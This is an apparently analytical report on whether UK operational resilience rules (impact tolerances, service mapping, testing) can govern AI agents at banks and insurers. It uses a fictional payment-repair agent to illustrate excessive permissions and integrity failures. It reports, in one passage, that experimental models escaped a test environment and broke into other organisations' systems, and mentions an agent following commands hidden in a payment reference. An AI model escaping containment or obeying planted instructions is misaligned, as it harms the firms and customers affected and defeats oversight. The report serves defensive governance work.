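# Operational resilience regulation as a template for governing AI agents in finance

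## What operational resilience rules require and what AI agents do in finance

Operational resilience is a firm's ability to prevent, respond to, recover from and learn from disruption to its operations. Financial regulators have been writing rules for it since the late 2010s. The United Kingdom's rules require a bank or insurer to identify the services that matter most to people outside the firm, set a limit on disruption to each, and test whether it can stay within those limits under severe stress.

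An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions with software tools to reach a goal. UK financial firms already use agents widely, mostly for low-stakes work. An agent can pay the wrong person or wrongly turn someone away while all of the firm's computers are working normally. Operational resilience rules are designed around disruption. Whether they can also govern agents depends on what the rules require of firms and what firms let their agents do.

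### Origins of the UK regime

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects consumers and markets. The Bank supervises payment systems and clearing houses, and its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) monitors the financial system as a whole. In July 2018 the Bank, the PRA and the FCA jointly published a discussion paper, *Building the UK financial sector’s operational resilience*, which already contained most of the ideas in today's rules.

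In April 2018, a failure at TSB, a high-street bank, locked thousands of customers out of their accounts, and some customers reported that they could see other people's details, according to PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Call For Backup Plans Following Bank IT Glitches*. Users of the Visa payment system also suffered a disruption that year. MoneySavingExpert (2018) reported at the time that the regulators' work on operational resilience was not a direct result of the TSB failure, and the dates support this. The FPC had set out a framework for resilience to cyber attacks in June 2017, and by June 2018 it was working out how long the economy could bear an interruption to vital services. It saw the TSB and Visa disruptions as a reminder that operational risk goes beyond cyber attacks.

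The TSB episode also involved two kinds of failure. Some customers could not log in because of an availability failure, in which the service stops or slows. Others logged in and found a stranger's account. This was an integrity failure, in which the service keeps running but its actions, outputs or records are wrong.

Much of the 2018 paper is about how firms should set priorities. The Bank of England and its co-authors wrote that firms may choose which IT systems to upgrade by age, tendency to fail or cost, and that this may do little to keep services going. They proposed starting from the service instead. A mortgage, for example, passes through many steps between the first application and later customer service, some of them handled by other companies, and a firm that studies one system at a time will miss most of those steps.

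They also asked boards to assume that disruption will happen. They reasoned that no firm can prevent every risk, and that firms often discover a dependency only after something has gone wrong. A board that accepts this spends less effort on making incidents less likely and more on planning what the firm will do during one.

The authorities consulted on detailed proposals in December 2019, and most of the 73 respondents to the FCA's consultation supported them. The FCA noted in its policy statement *Building operational resilience* (PS21/3, March 2021) that firms which had mapped their services before the Covid-19 pandemic were in a much stronger position when it came, because they could quickly identify key workers and move them to home working. The PRA issued its own expectations the same month in supervisory statement SS1/21. The rules took effect on 31 March 2022 and gave firms until 31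 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their limits.

### The steps a firm has to take

SS1/21 covers banks, building societies, insurers and some investment firms. The FCA's rules also cover investment exchanges, payment companies and electronic money firms. The PRA is concerned with the safety of the firm, the protection of insurance policyholders and, for firms large enough to affect it, the stability of the financial system. The FCA is concerned with intolerable harm to consumers and with market integrity.

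Firms first list their important business services. These are services to outside users that, if disrupted, could cause intolerable harm to clients or threaten the firm or financial stability. The PRA expects the list to be fairly short. Each entry must also be specific. In the FCA's example, access to an online mortgage account and telephone mortgage banking are two separate services, while "mortgages" is a collection of services and does not qualify. Payroll and human resources do not qualify either, because their users are inside the firm.

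The firm then maps each service on the list by documenting the people, processes, technology, facilities and information it needs, including anything outside suppliers provide. The map also includes the internal functions that the service depends on. If a trading desk cannot execute a trade until the risk department clears it, the PRA treats the clearance process as part of the chain that has to be resilient.

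The firm then sets an impact tolerance, which is the maximum tolerable disruption to an important business service. The tolerance must include a length of time, and the firm must also consider adding other measures, such as the volume or value of interrupted transactions. One way to set it is to imagine the service unavailable for one day, then two, and so on until the harm becomes unacceptable. If a firm judges that five days without the service would put UK financial stability at risk, the tolerance must be shorter than five days. A firm regulated by both regulators sets a tolerance for each. In the PRA's example, a company that holds securities for asset managers judges that disruption would harm consumers after six hours and put its own soundness at risk after eight. It may organise its defences around the shorter limit.

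Firms must set these limits without considering the cause or probability of the disruption, so the same limit applies to a flood, a cyber attack and a botched software update.

Firms then test whether they would stay within tolerance in severe but plausible scenarios, which are stresses bad enough to strain the service and credible enough to plan for. The test can be a paper exercise, a simulation or a trial on live systems. It concentrates on response and recovery, because the tolerance is set on the assumption that an incident has already happened. The PRA wants firms to include some scenarios in which they expect to fail, since it is useful for managers and supervisors to know where the service would fail. It accepts that some firms could not stay within tolerance if power or telecommunications went down. Choosing scenarios takes judgement, and cyber events and AI agents both lack the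 decades of data that financial stress tests can draw on. In 2018 the FPC made this point about cyber events and said it would therefore rely on experts.

When testing or mapping exposes a weakness, the firm has to fix it on a timetable that matches the potential harm. The PRA is unlikely to accept a complicated business model or cross-border operations as an excuse. It concedes that rapid technological change may leave a firm unable to stay within tolerance until its resilience catches up. A bank that introduces agents quickly could try to rely on that concession, although the same document calls for prompt remediation.

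The last step is to report to the board, which approves the list of services, the tolerances and a written self-assessment that sets out the firm's vulnerabilities and the scenarios in which it would fail. Directors need not be technical experts, but together they must know enough to challenge management. The executive in charge of operations, if the firm has one, has overall responsibility for implementing the policy. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience of the financial sector* explains that supervisors review the self-assessments and compare them across the industry. Firms need to review their services, maps and self-assessment regularly, so the work continues after the March 2025 deadline.

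The FPC also has a tolerance for payments across the financial system as a whole. It expects the system to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in a severe but plausible scenario. If restoring the service is impossible or would itself damage stability, the FPC accepts other ways of limiting the harm. The Bank of England gives the example of a bank granting customers an overdraft so they can keep shopping while incoming payments are stuck.

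### How other countries' rules compare

Other authorities arrived at similar rules at about the same time. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree global standards for banks, issued its Principles for Operational Resilience in March 2021. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) describes them as a refinement of the Committee's earlier principles on operational risk, outsourcing and business continuity. HSF Kramer's *UK regulators release final operational resilience policies* (2021) notes that the UK authorities discussed how their approach diverges from Basel's in a paper accompanying the final UK rules. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, has applied since January 2025. Australia's prudential regulator has applied its standard CPS 230 since July 2025. In 2020, the three US federal banking agencies published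 a paper on sound practices for the largest banks.

| Regime | Legal status | Limit on disruption | Main difference from the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK: SS1/21 and PS21/3 | Binding rules, with guidance | An impact tolerance for each important business service, always with a time measure | – |
| EU: DORA | Binding on most types of financial firm | Recovery objectives for each function; the firm also analyses its impact tolerance for technology disruption | Confined to information and communication technology, with far more detailed controls, tests and incident reports |
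| Basel principles | Global standard for banks, without direct legal force | A tolerance for disruption to critical operations | The limit is the disruption a bank is willing to accept |
| Australia: CPS 230 | Binding on banks, insurers and pension trustees | Tolerances for time, for data loss and for minimum service during a disruption | Data loss is a compulsory measure |
| US: sound practices paper | Guidance for the largest banks | A tolerance for disruption that follows from the bank's risk appetite | Gathers existing rules and guidance and adds no new requirement |

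Two of these differences matter for agents. First, DORA regulates technology directly, so it covers an agent whatever service the agent supports and gives the firm detailed controls to apply, while the UK regime covers an agent only if it supports a service on the firm's list. Second, the Australian standard requires every firm to measure lost data as well as time. Wrong data is a different problem, but a firm that already measures lost data has a start on measuring wrong data too.

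### What makes a system an agent

A chatbot answers a question, such as one about a customer's overdraft, and a person decides what to do with the answer. A fixed algorithm acts, but it follows steps its programmers wrote. For example, a rule that blocks card payments above a certain sum from an unfamiliar country does the same thing every time, and an engineer can read the code to find out why.

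Developers give an AI agent a goal and a set of tools, and the model chooses which tools to use, and in what order, based on what each step returns. Two runs on nearly identical cases can therefore take different routes. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, described how the technology developed in *Agents of change* (2026), a speech at a European Central Bank forum. Around the start of the decade, generative systems created content on request. From late 2024, developers trained them to reason through requests, and now they can chain actions together autonomously.

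The model only generates text. Ordinary software surrounds it, and developers give that software a list of tools with short descriptions, such as looking up an account, searching past transactions, drafting a letter or issuing a refund. When the model's output contains a request for a tool in the agreed format, the software runs the tool and passes the result back to the model, which then generates its next request. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the software reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

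That surrounding software and the credentials behind each tool determine what an agent is permitted to do. For example, a bank might give an agent that handles disputed card payments access only to read transaction records, so that it can only recommend an outcome to an employee. The bank might add a tool that refunds up to £50 without approval, and require an employee to approve larger refunds. Or it might give the agent an account that can refund any amount and close the case. The bank could use the same model in all three arrangements, but the autonomy level, meaning how far an agent may act without human approval, would differ, and so would the damage a mistake could do. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail financial services, has a chapter on this spectrum of autonomy.

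### How far UK firms let agents act

The best evidence on UK practice comes from a survey that the Bank and the FCA run every two years. They published the fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The figures here come from DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which contained the detailed questions about agents. Among those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within twelve months.

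| Autonomy level | What the agent may do | Share of full respondents | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Recommend; a person decides | 80% | 84 |
| Action within rules | Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
| Broad autonomy | Start and carry out actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% | 2 |

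A firm can appear in several rows, because it may run many agents under different rules. The most common agents help with office productivity and writing code. Only 16% of respondents used agents for automated customer communications, and 34% would do so if they carried out their plans. For the most sensitive tasks, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, no more than 9% used agents or planned to within the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report summarised in November by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

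The regulators presented these numbers as evidence about the firms that replied, and warned against comparing them directly with earlier editions of the survey. The share of firms using any kind of AI was 58% in 2022 and 75% in 2024, and is 86% now. About 105 firms replied, so the broad-autonomy figure is based on roughly two of them, and a handful of different replies would change it a lot. The firms also reported on themselves, and only around half said they monitor their AI systems on an ongoing basis.

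Other surveys report quite different figures. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, CIO Dive reported. *An eye on AI in financial services*, from the law firm Burges Salmon, discusses a global survey in which more than half of firms were experimenting with agents and about 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. In the Bank's survey, an agent that refunds £50 under a fixed cap would probably count as acting within predefined rules, but another researcher could reasonably call it autonomous.

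For resilience, the 46% is more informative than the 2%. Nearly half of the firms that answered already have agents that act within rules, and an action the rules permit can still be wrong. The 22% with conditional autonomy depend on employees to read what they approve, which may be a weaker safeguard than it appears. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported in February that industry participants saw traditional validation and control concepts under strain as agents moved into core processes.

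### The dispute over existing rules

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). The committee concluded that the authorities were doing too little to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets, and urged them to abandon their "wait and see" approach. It called for stress tests specific to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026). It also asked for FCA guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee.

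The Bank rejected the criticism on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter in which Breeden (2026) told the committee's chair that the Bank was already acting and pointed to years of work. A joint discussion paper in 2022 had explained how existing rules apply to AI, and many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to safe adoption. In 2023 the PRA had issued principles for model risk management, the rules and practices a bank uses to inventory, validate and monitor the models it relies on. Those principles apply to any technology, though the PRA wrote them partly with AI in mind. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had published two severe but plausible scenarios in which attackers use AI, and the Bank was working to include AI in its cyber and operational tests.

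The letter defends "technology-agnostic" regulation, meaning rules that set the outcome a firm must achieve whatever tools it uses. Breeden had some evidence for patience, since the FPC had found that firms were not yet using generative or agentic AI in ways that threatened the system as a whole. But the FPC expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly, and asked for further work on agents in payments and markets. The Bank promised to keep its approach under review.

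Three months later Breeden was more direct. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," the deputy governor said on 30 June, adding that a human in the loop for every agent action was unlikely to be realistic and that more sophisticated arrangements for governance and accountability might be necessary. Breeden said this after discussing agents in trading and payments, but did not specify which frameworks fall short or where. In the same speech Breeden called for stronger operational resilience as a defence against cyber attacks and faulty software patches, but did not propose the regime as a way to govern a firm's own agents.

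On 24 November, the FCA published more specific expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could themselves come within financial regulation as their products become able to arrange borrowing, make payments and take investment decisions for consumers.

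### Resilience as a template

Operational resilience rules are attractive for governing AI agents because they require little knowledge of how the technology works inside. A bank cannot list in advance every way an agent might go wrong, and under SS1/21 it does not have to, because the impact tolerance applies whatever the cause. The bank only has to state how much harm to a service is too much and show that it can stay below that level. Model risk management depends more on understanding the model. When the PRA discussed AI with banks' chief risk officers in October 2025, explainability and independent validation were both on the agenda. In a resilience test where an agent approves bad refunds, the firm can measure how many it approves, how quickly the firm notices and how long it takes to return to manual processing, even if nobody can explain why the model did it.

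Resilience rules are built on the assumption that failures will happen, which also suits agents. Developers cannot guarantee how an agent will behave in a situation they did not test, so requiring proof of safety before deployment would either keep agents out of finance or lead regulators to accept weak proof. UK firms have already named their services, mapped them and made boards and senior executives answerable for the results, so regulators would be extending an existing routine. Because the rules apply to services, whatever technology delivers them, they also fit the technology-agnostic approach that the Bank wants to keep.

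One objection to this is that the authorities had outages in mind. The PRA bases its approach on disruptions that leave firms "unable to provide their services for a period". It suggests that firms find a tolerance by imagining the service unavailable for longer and longer, and that they make tests harder by removing more resources or removing them for longer. An insurer's agent could reject valid claims all week while the system stayed up, which would not resemble any of these examples.

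SS1/21 is worded more broadly than its examples. The PRA states that a service which continues with insufficient integrity is outside its tolerance, and it wants firms to test their recovery plans for integrity as well as availability. It also recognises that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm cannot vouch for its data. In 2018 the Bank of England and its co-authors had already named data integrity as a possible measure of tolerance. A supervisor who wanted to treat a misbehaving agent as a disruption would therefore have some text to rely on. But the PRA's one example of lost integrity concerns data, and an agent can make a bad decision on perfectly good data. Each tolerance also applies to a single disruption, regardless of how often disruptions occur. That works for a fire in a data centre but is much harder to apply to an agent that makes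 a few small mistakes every hour, none of which would count as an incident.

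## Mapping which services an agent can affect

Before a firm can limit the harm an agent does, it has to know which services the agent can reach. UK firms already map what each important business service needs in order to run. A firm that uses an agent also has to start from the agent and list everything it can change. Without that list, a bank could have accurate maps of all its services and still not know that an agent in one department can alter another department's payments.

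### Choosing services and mapping them

The FCA's handbook chapter *SYSC 15A Operational resilience* lists thirteen factors for firms to weigh when they identify their important business services. These include how many clients use the service, how vulnerable those clients are, how urgently they need it, whether they could get it elsewhere, how sensitive the data is, and whether a disruption could damage the firm's finances or reputation or cause it to breach a legal obligation. The PRA's list includes many of the same factors.

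These factors mostly measure how much a disruption would matter. They do not depend on who or what does the work, so giving a service to an agent does not by itself put the service on the list. That makes sense for outages, because a customer who cannot pay a bill suffers equally whoever was supposed to process the payment. It works less well for agents, because a bank might reasonably decide that customers can wait a few weeks for a reply to a complaint and leave complaint handling off its list. If the bank then gave that work to an agent that wrongly rejected thousands of complaints, conduct rules would still apply, but the resilience rules would not require the bank to map the agent.

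The firm must map each service on the list in enough detail to find vulnerabilities and fix them, but the PRA leaves the method to the firm. Where a supplier is involved, the FCA also expects the firm to understand the people and systems behind the supplier's service. The PRA lets firms ask suppliers to provide their own maps, but accepts other forms of assurance.

The PRA also wants the map to help a firm consider what would happen if a resource became unavailable. That is the right question for a data centre, but for an agent the firm also needs to ask what would happen if it stayed available and did the wrong thing.

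Firms' existing maps have weaknesses that agents would make worse. The FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026), a review of firms' self-assessments published in March, found good progress overall but criticised firms' mapping, according to two sellers of compliance software. 6clicks says firms had mapped their own technology but treated outside suppliers as "endpoints", without tracing what those suppliers depended on. Decision Focus' *One year in* reports that firms documented IT systems but gave too little weight to people, facilities, processes and information. Both problems affect an agent that runs on an outside company's model, because its behaviour depends on that supplier, the records it reads and the employees who check its work.

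The EU's DORA has two counterparts to the UK map. A firm must keep an inventory of the business functions that its technology supports, with the systems and data behind each one and the links between them. It must also keep a register of all its contracts with outside suppliers of information and communication technology (ICT), in a standard format that marks which contracts support critical or important functions. Supervisors collect these registers and can see which suppliers many firms share. The register is of limited use for tracking agents because it is organized by contract. If a bank runs a hundred agents on one company's model, the register may show a single agreement and nothing about what each agent can do. The inventory is a better place to record each agent's capabilities.

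### A payment-repair agent, mapped twice

This section and later ones use the example of a fictional bank with an agent that repairs rejected customer payments. Payments fail for routine reasons, such as a mistyped account number or a sort code that no longer exists. The agent reads the rejection message, looks up the customer's record and earlier payments to the same payee, corrects the faulty detail and resubmits the payment. It handles 300 payments an hour, averaging £2,000 each, for an hourly total of £600,000. It acts within set rules, and employees see only the cases it passes to them. The model behind it runs on the provider's servers.

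The bank has given the agent read access to customer records and write access to payment instructions. Suppose the bank keeps all outgoing instructions in one database, and its engineers connected the agent through an account they had created for an older repair program. That account can edit any instruction in the database. The bank would then get different maps depending on whether it recorded the access it intended the agent to have or the access the account provides.

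| | Map by intended task | Map by actual permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Payments it can change | Rejected customer payments | Any instruction in the database, rejected or not |
| Details it can change | The one that caused the rejection | Any, including payee, amount and date |
| Customer records it can read | Those of customers with a rejected payment | Those of every customer |
| Services it can affect | One-off customer payments | One-off payments, standing orders and business customers' payroll runs |
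| Employees who need to know about it | The payment repair team | Also the teams behind standing orders and payroll |
| What the model provider may receive | Details of rejected payments | Any customer record the agent reads |

The payroll team's own map would probably not include the repair agent, because the rules require firms to map the resources *necessary* to deliver a service, and payroll runs without the agent. The team could have followed the rules exactly and still have no warning that the agent can change an employee's bank details on payday.

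The existing rules offer a way to find the connection. Both regulators ask firms to consider resources shared by several services when setting impact tolerances, and the payment database would appear on the maps for all three services. An analyst who checked which accounts can write to that database would find the agent. But the analyst would have to think of checking, because a map drawn to plan for outages only needs to show that the services depend on the database.

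The wider map shows what the agent could do but gives little indication of what it is likely to do. The bank has instructed the model to repair rejected payments, and the model might never affect anything else. But an instruction is a weaker barrier than a missing permission, because the model might misread a case or follow a command that a criminal has hidden in a payment reference.

Some banks have started to limit their agents' permissions. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into systems at several organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several large and mid-sized US banks have since restricted the credentials they give agents and separated them from critical systems, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). They are also adding agents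 to their existing programs for managing employees' access. Reuters relied on a few unnamed sources for each measure, so its report is better evidence of a trend than of common practice.

### Dependencies that change from run to run

The payment-repair agent is easy to map because it has only two permissions. Many agents have more tools and choose among them as they work. Such an agent might need only the customer's record to repair one rejected payment, but consult an outside directory of bank codes for the next. A map based on one day's work could therefore omit a system the agent uses the next day.

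A firm can map every tool the agent is able to call, whether or not it has called it yet. The map will include some dependencies that rarely matter, but it will not leave any out. This is practical when the list of tools is short and stable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes companies where the list is long and keeps changing. The payments company Stripe has a platform that connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and its teams continuously create and change their own agents. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. On platforms like these, the software determines at the start of each session which tools an agent has.

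Agents can also call other agents. Hsu and colleagues give the example of one agent that retrieves data, a second that constructs a transaction and a third that submits it. No single agent can make a payment, but the three together can, and a firm that reviewed each agent's permissions separately might miss this. The map has to show which agents may pass work or credentials to each other and what they can do together.

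A supplier can add an agent to a product that a bank already uses, and an employee with administrator rights can switch it on. The product is already in the bank's inventory and the contract is already in its DORA register, so neither record has to change. The agent may also run with the user's permissions, which could be far broader than its task requires.

Hsu and colleagues write that many institutions struggle to say which agents they have in production, what those agents may do and how they are contained. They give no figures, but the claim is easy to believe for a company where thousands of employees build agents. They also suggest that firms with a mix of old and new systems may be unable to list every tool an agent can use, and that any agent without such a list deserves close scrutiny.

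### Describing an agent so that someone can check it

Hsu and colleagues propose a standard description, the agent reliability profile, which a firm would write for each agent it runs. Hsu formerly led the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, and now works partly at MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. The paper, a working draft from September 2026, defines an agent's boundary as

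S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, which ranges from T0, for a system that only reads or suggests, to T4, for one that acts without approval within limits enforced by software. O is the domain in which the agent should work, including the task, data, customers and jurisdiction. A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action the firm permits and prohibits, respectively, drawn from a list of twelve that ranges from reading a record to creating further agents. C is the set of controls around the agent, such as spending caps, approval steps and logs.

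Each part of the description is testable because it can turn out to be false. A firm may state that a person reviews every important action when the approval log records employees accepting everything within seconds. It may describe an agent as read-only when the agent's credential allows it to write. It may list a spending cap that nobody switched on.

The payment-repair agent would be roughly T3, because it completes the task by itself and asks for help when it is unsure. Its actions are harder to classify. Correcting a field in a database looks like an internal write, which the paper rates as reversible. But the bank's systems then send the corrected payment without further human action, so the agent is effectively moving funds, which the paper rates as irreversible. A firm that classified the action as only a database edit would understate the risk. This would be one of the borderline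 cases that Hsu and colleagues expect to take up committee time. The distinction also matters to the FCA, whose main concern, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), is agents that go beyond giving information and start moving money, borrowing or investing at speed and scale.

A profile can be backed by three levels of evidence. At Level 1, the firm compiles the profile from its own documents and system settings without running the agent. At Level 2 the firm tests the agent, and at Level 3 an independent assessor does. A firm can have stronger evidence for some parts of the profile than for others, and the overall rating is that of the weakest part. Even Level 1 would be useful for mapping, because the firm compares its policy with the permissions it has actually granted. That comparison should expose the payment-repair agent's access to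 payroll.

The paper contains no trial results. Its authors propose first testing whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words, but they have not yet done so. They also acknowledge that firms have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. The proposal is a sensible way to organise what a firm should know about an agent, but nobody has shown that firms can produce these profiles cheaply or that agents with good profiles cause fewer incidents.

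The Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), which regulates firms in Dubai's international financial centre, published *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) with the Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation Initiative. The paper is mainly about cyber attacks, but its chapter on controlling agents treats capability, access and intended authority as separate matters. In the bank example, capability is what the model can work out and do, access is the whole payment database, and intended authority is the repair of rejected payments. The map by intended task records intended authority, and the map by permissions records access. Neither map records capability, which can change when the provider updates the model, even if the bank changes nothing.

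The DFSA paper also asks whether firms control intended outcomes as well as permitted actions. A map of permissions can cover only the actions. If the payment-repair agent corrects a rejected payment but sends it to the wrong person, it has taken a permitted action with a result the bank did not want. Narrower permissions would protect payroll from the agent but would not prevent this mistake.

The DFSA says the paper is not policy and creates no requirements. Bryan Zhang, co-creator of the Cambridge initiative, hopes it will be a starting point for shared evidence and tools. For now, the paper gives firms useful distinctions, but they would need something like the profiles to turn them into tests.

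### Keeping the map current

UK firms must review their maps at least once a year. The FCA also requires a review after a material change to the firm's business, its important business services or its impact tolerances. Giving an agent a new tool, a wider credential or a new version of the model might not count as any of these. The PRA's wording is broader. It expects an update after any "significant change", but does not say whether a model update counts. DORA ties inventory updates more closely to major changes in technology. Hsu and colleagues propose much more frequent updates, with sample profiles that expire after one month, or earlier if the model, the tools or the controls change materially.

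At that pace, a firm could not rely on interviews and spreadsheets. It would need an entry for each agent that lists its owner, the model and version, the tools, the credentials and any other agents it may call. Software would have to fill in most of this from the systems that grant access, compare it with the agent's intended task and alert the owner when the two differ. For agents that pick their tools at run time, the firm would also need a log of what each session could use. For bought software, it would depend on suppliers to tell it before they add an agent, and on its own administrators to report when they switch one on.

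A board cannot approve a map that changes every day, but it could approve limits on what agents can do. Hsu and colleagues suggest this for platforms on which employees build their own agents. The platform's software would block every agent from exceeding a set level of autonomy, taking actions outside a set list, or using data it has no authority to use. Directors would review these limits in the annual self-assessment, and the detailed map could change as often as necessary. The drawback is that one fault in the platform's controls would affect every agent built on it.

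Shrinking an agent's reach is often easier than keeping an accurate record of it. The fictional bank could replace the agent's write access with a tool that accepts only rejected payments and changes only the account number or sort code. The map based on the agent's permissions would then nearly match the map based on its intended task, and the standing order and payroll teams could ignore the agent. The agent would be somewhat less useful, because it would have to pass a payment with the wrong date to an employee.

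## Impact tolerances when the service runs but the agent is wrong

Narrower permissions would keep the payment-repair agent away from payroll, but it could still send rejected payments to the wrong people many times an hour. The bank therefore also needs a limit on how much of this it can bear. In the resilience rules, that limit is the impact tolerance, which firms usually express as hours without the service. The service keeps running while an agent misdirects payments, so a tolerance that counts only hours of outage would not capture the harm.

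### How a firm sets a tolerance

The PRA defines an impact tolerance as the "maximum tolerable level of disruption", which firms measure in time and in "any other relevant metrics". The FCA uses nearly the same words and adds that the limit should fall at the point where further disruption could cause intolerable harm to even one client, or put the financial system or orderly markets at risk.

A bank that answers to both regulators therefore has to consider harm to itself and the financial system for the PRA, and harm to its clients and the markets for the FCA. The FCA expects the threshold for intolerable harm to vary between firms, so it described the term instead of defining it. Clients suffer intolerable harm when they cannot easily recover, for instance because the firm cannot restore them to the correct financial position, or because the damage is serious, non-financial and beyond remedy.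 Ordinary harm and inconvenience are less severe, and the firm can put them right without lasting effects.

Some insurers use a finer scale. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Indicators of Harm* (2025), a guide for firms in the Lloyd's insurance market, has a grade called "inconvenience" for cases where customers lose no money and the effect is brief. The customers may still be unhappy after the insurer fixes the problem and compensates them. Insurers can combine the grade with the percentage of customers or transactions affected.

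The same mistake by an agent can fall at different points on either scale. If an agent misdirects £2,000 of a customer's money and the bank refunds it the next morning, the customer has probably suffered only an inconvenience. But if the money was part of a house deposit and the purchase collapses, the harm may be intolerable.

Two respondents to the PRA's consultation warned that, where time is a poor measure of disruption, a compulsory time limit could turn the work into a compliance exercise. The PRA replied that firms need a time limit to plan for continuity, and that a common measure gives some consistency. The FCA similarly reasoned that a firm may have very little time to react before harm becomes intolerable, and that a shared measure makes it possible to compare firms.

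Firms may add other measures to the time limit. The FCA accepted several that respondents suggested, including cost, the volume and type of transactions, the number and kind of customers affected, and the possible effect on markets. Its example combined a time limit with a certain level of customer complaints. The PRA suggests a minimum percentage of normal capacity over a set period, and its 2019 consultation mentioned caps on the value or number of transactions affected. Banks under both regulators can also set sub-tolerances, so a bank could write a limit for a single agent.

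A tolerance differs from a risk appetite, which is the amount of risk a firm is willing to take to pursue its business aims. Risk appetite depends on both likelihood and impact, so a bank might accept a small loss every week but only a remote chance of a large one. A tolerance does not depend on likelihood, and the PRA's chart shows it as a fixed line at a high level of impact. The PRA expects a severe incident to take a firm beyond its risk appetite even if the firm stays within its tolerance.

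Firms also set recovery time objectives, which are easy to confuse with tolerances. A recovery time objective is the longest a firm should take to get the service working again. The FCA points out that a firm usually still has a backlog to process at that point, and that firms therefore commonly set the objective well inside the tolerance. A bank with a tolerance of 24 hours might aim to restart its payment system within 16, leaving eight hours to clear the queue. After an agent has made mistakes, the bank instead has to find the wrong payments among the right ones and try to get the money back.

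### Tolerances the regulators have published

The regulators have published several worked examples. In the table below, only the FPC's limit on payments is in force, and the others were written for imaginary firms.

| Service | Limit | What the limit measures | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical payments across the UK | End of the day they are due | Time | Bank of England |
| Checking a current account balance | 84 hours | Time without accurate balances | PRA |
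| High-value payments that a large bank makes for firms without direct access to the payment system | End of the business day | Time | PRA |
| Annuity payments | 36 hours | Time | PRA |
| Payments from an e-wallet | 2 hours | Time | FCA |
| Motor insurance claims | 2 days | Time | FCA |
| Buying and selling for an investment fund | £30 million | Payouts for trade errors | FCA |

The limits vary because harm develops at different speeds. The e-wallet company sets a limit of two hours because some customers rely on it for all their money and have no card to use instead. The motor insurer allows two days because its main concern is customers who need a courtesy car.

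Two of the examples concern wrong outputs. In the PRA's balance-checking example, a bank judges that after four days without accurate balances, customers might close their accounts or investors might stop funding it, so it sets the limit at 84 hours. But this limit measures an accuracy problem in hours and doesn't distinguish a missing balance from a wrong one. A customer who sees no balance will probably be cautious, while one who sees £500 too much may spend it.

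The asset manager in the FCA's example is a closer precedent for agents. It could not find one overall tolerance for generating orders, because a fault there might lead to late or incorrect trades later in the process. But it already had a £30 million threshold for payouts on trade errors, which the FCA included among its illustrations of how firms might set tolerances. A limit on an agent's mistakes could take the same form, but the threshold measures the firm's costs, which may be a poor guide to the harm its clients suffer.

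### Availability failures and integrity failures

The Independent's *Bank of England outage hits key payments systems* describes a typical availability failure. CHAPS, the UK system for high-value payments, stopped for about six hours one Monday, and people buying homes faced delays. That afternoon the Bank said it had fixed the problem and would soon resume settlement, with a backlog to work through. In a failure like this, users find out almost at once, harm grows for as long as the service is down, and most of it ends when the service returns.

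Users may not notice an integrity failure for hours or days. The harm grows with the number of wrong actions, so a busy service does more damage than a quiet one over the same period. Restoring normal service doesn't correct the earlier mistakes. The firm's first step should be to stop the faulty service quickly, whereas in an outage it should be to restart the service quickly. A bank that thinks only about its 24-hour limit might hesitate to switch off a faulty agent, because the downtime would count towards that limit.

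The regulators have partly dealt with this. The PRA has said that a service with insufficient integrity is outside its tolerance, and the FCA told firms that resuming a compromised service does not count as staying within tolerance. Firms may resume a degraded service if they have checked that it is safe and that the benefits of resuming outweigh those of waiting. The FCA's handbook also lists loss of data integrity as a factor in setting a tolerance, and the corruption or manipulation of critical data as a scenario to test.

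Neither regulator has put a figure on sufficient integrity. One respondent asked the FCA for criteria to identify a service that is still operating but has degraded to the point of failure. The FCA agreed that services can degrade in this way but left firms to choose their own measures. The PRA's percentage of normal capacity does not solve the problem because it measures how much work the service does, so an agent that processes every payment but sends 4% of them to the wrong people would still count as running at full capacity.

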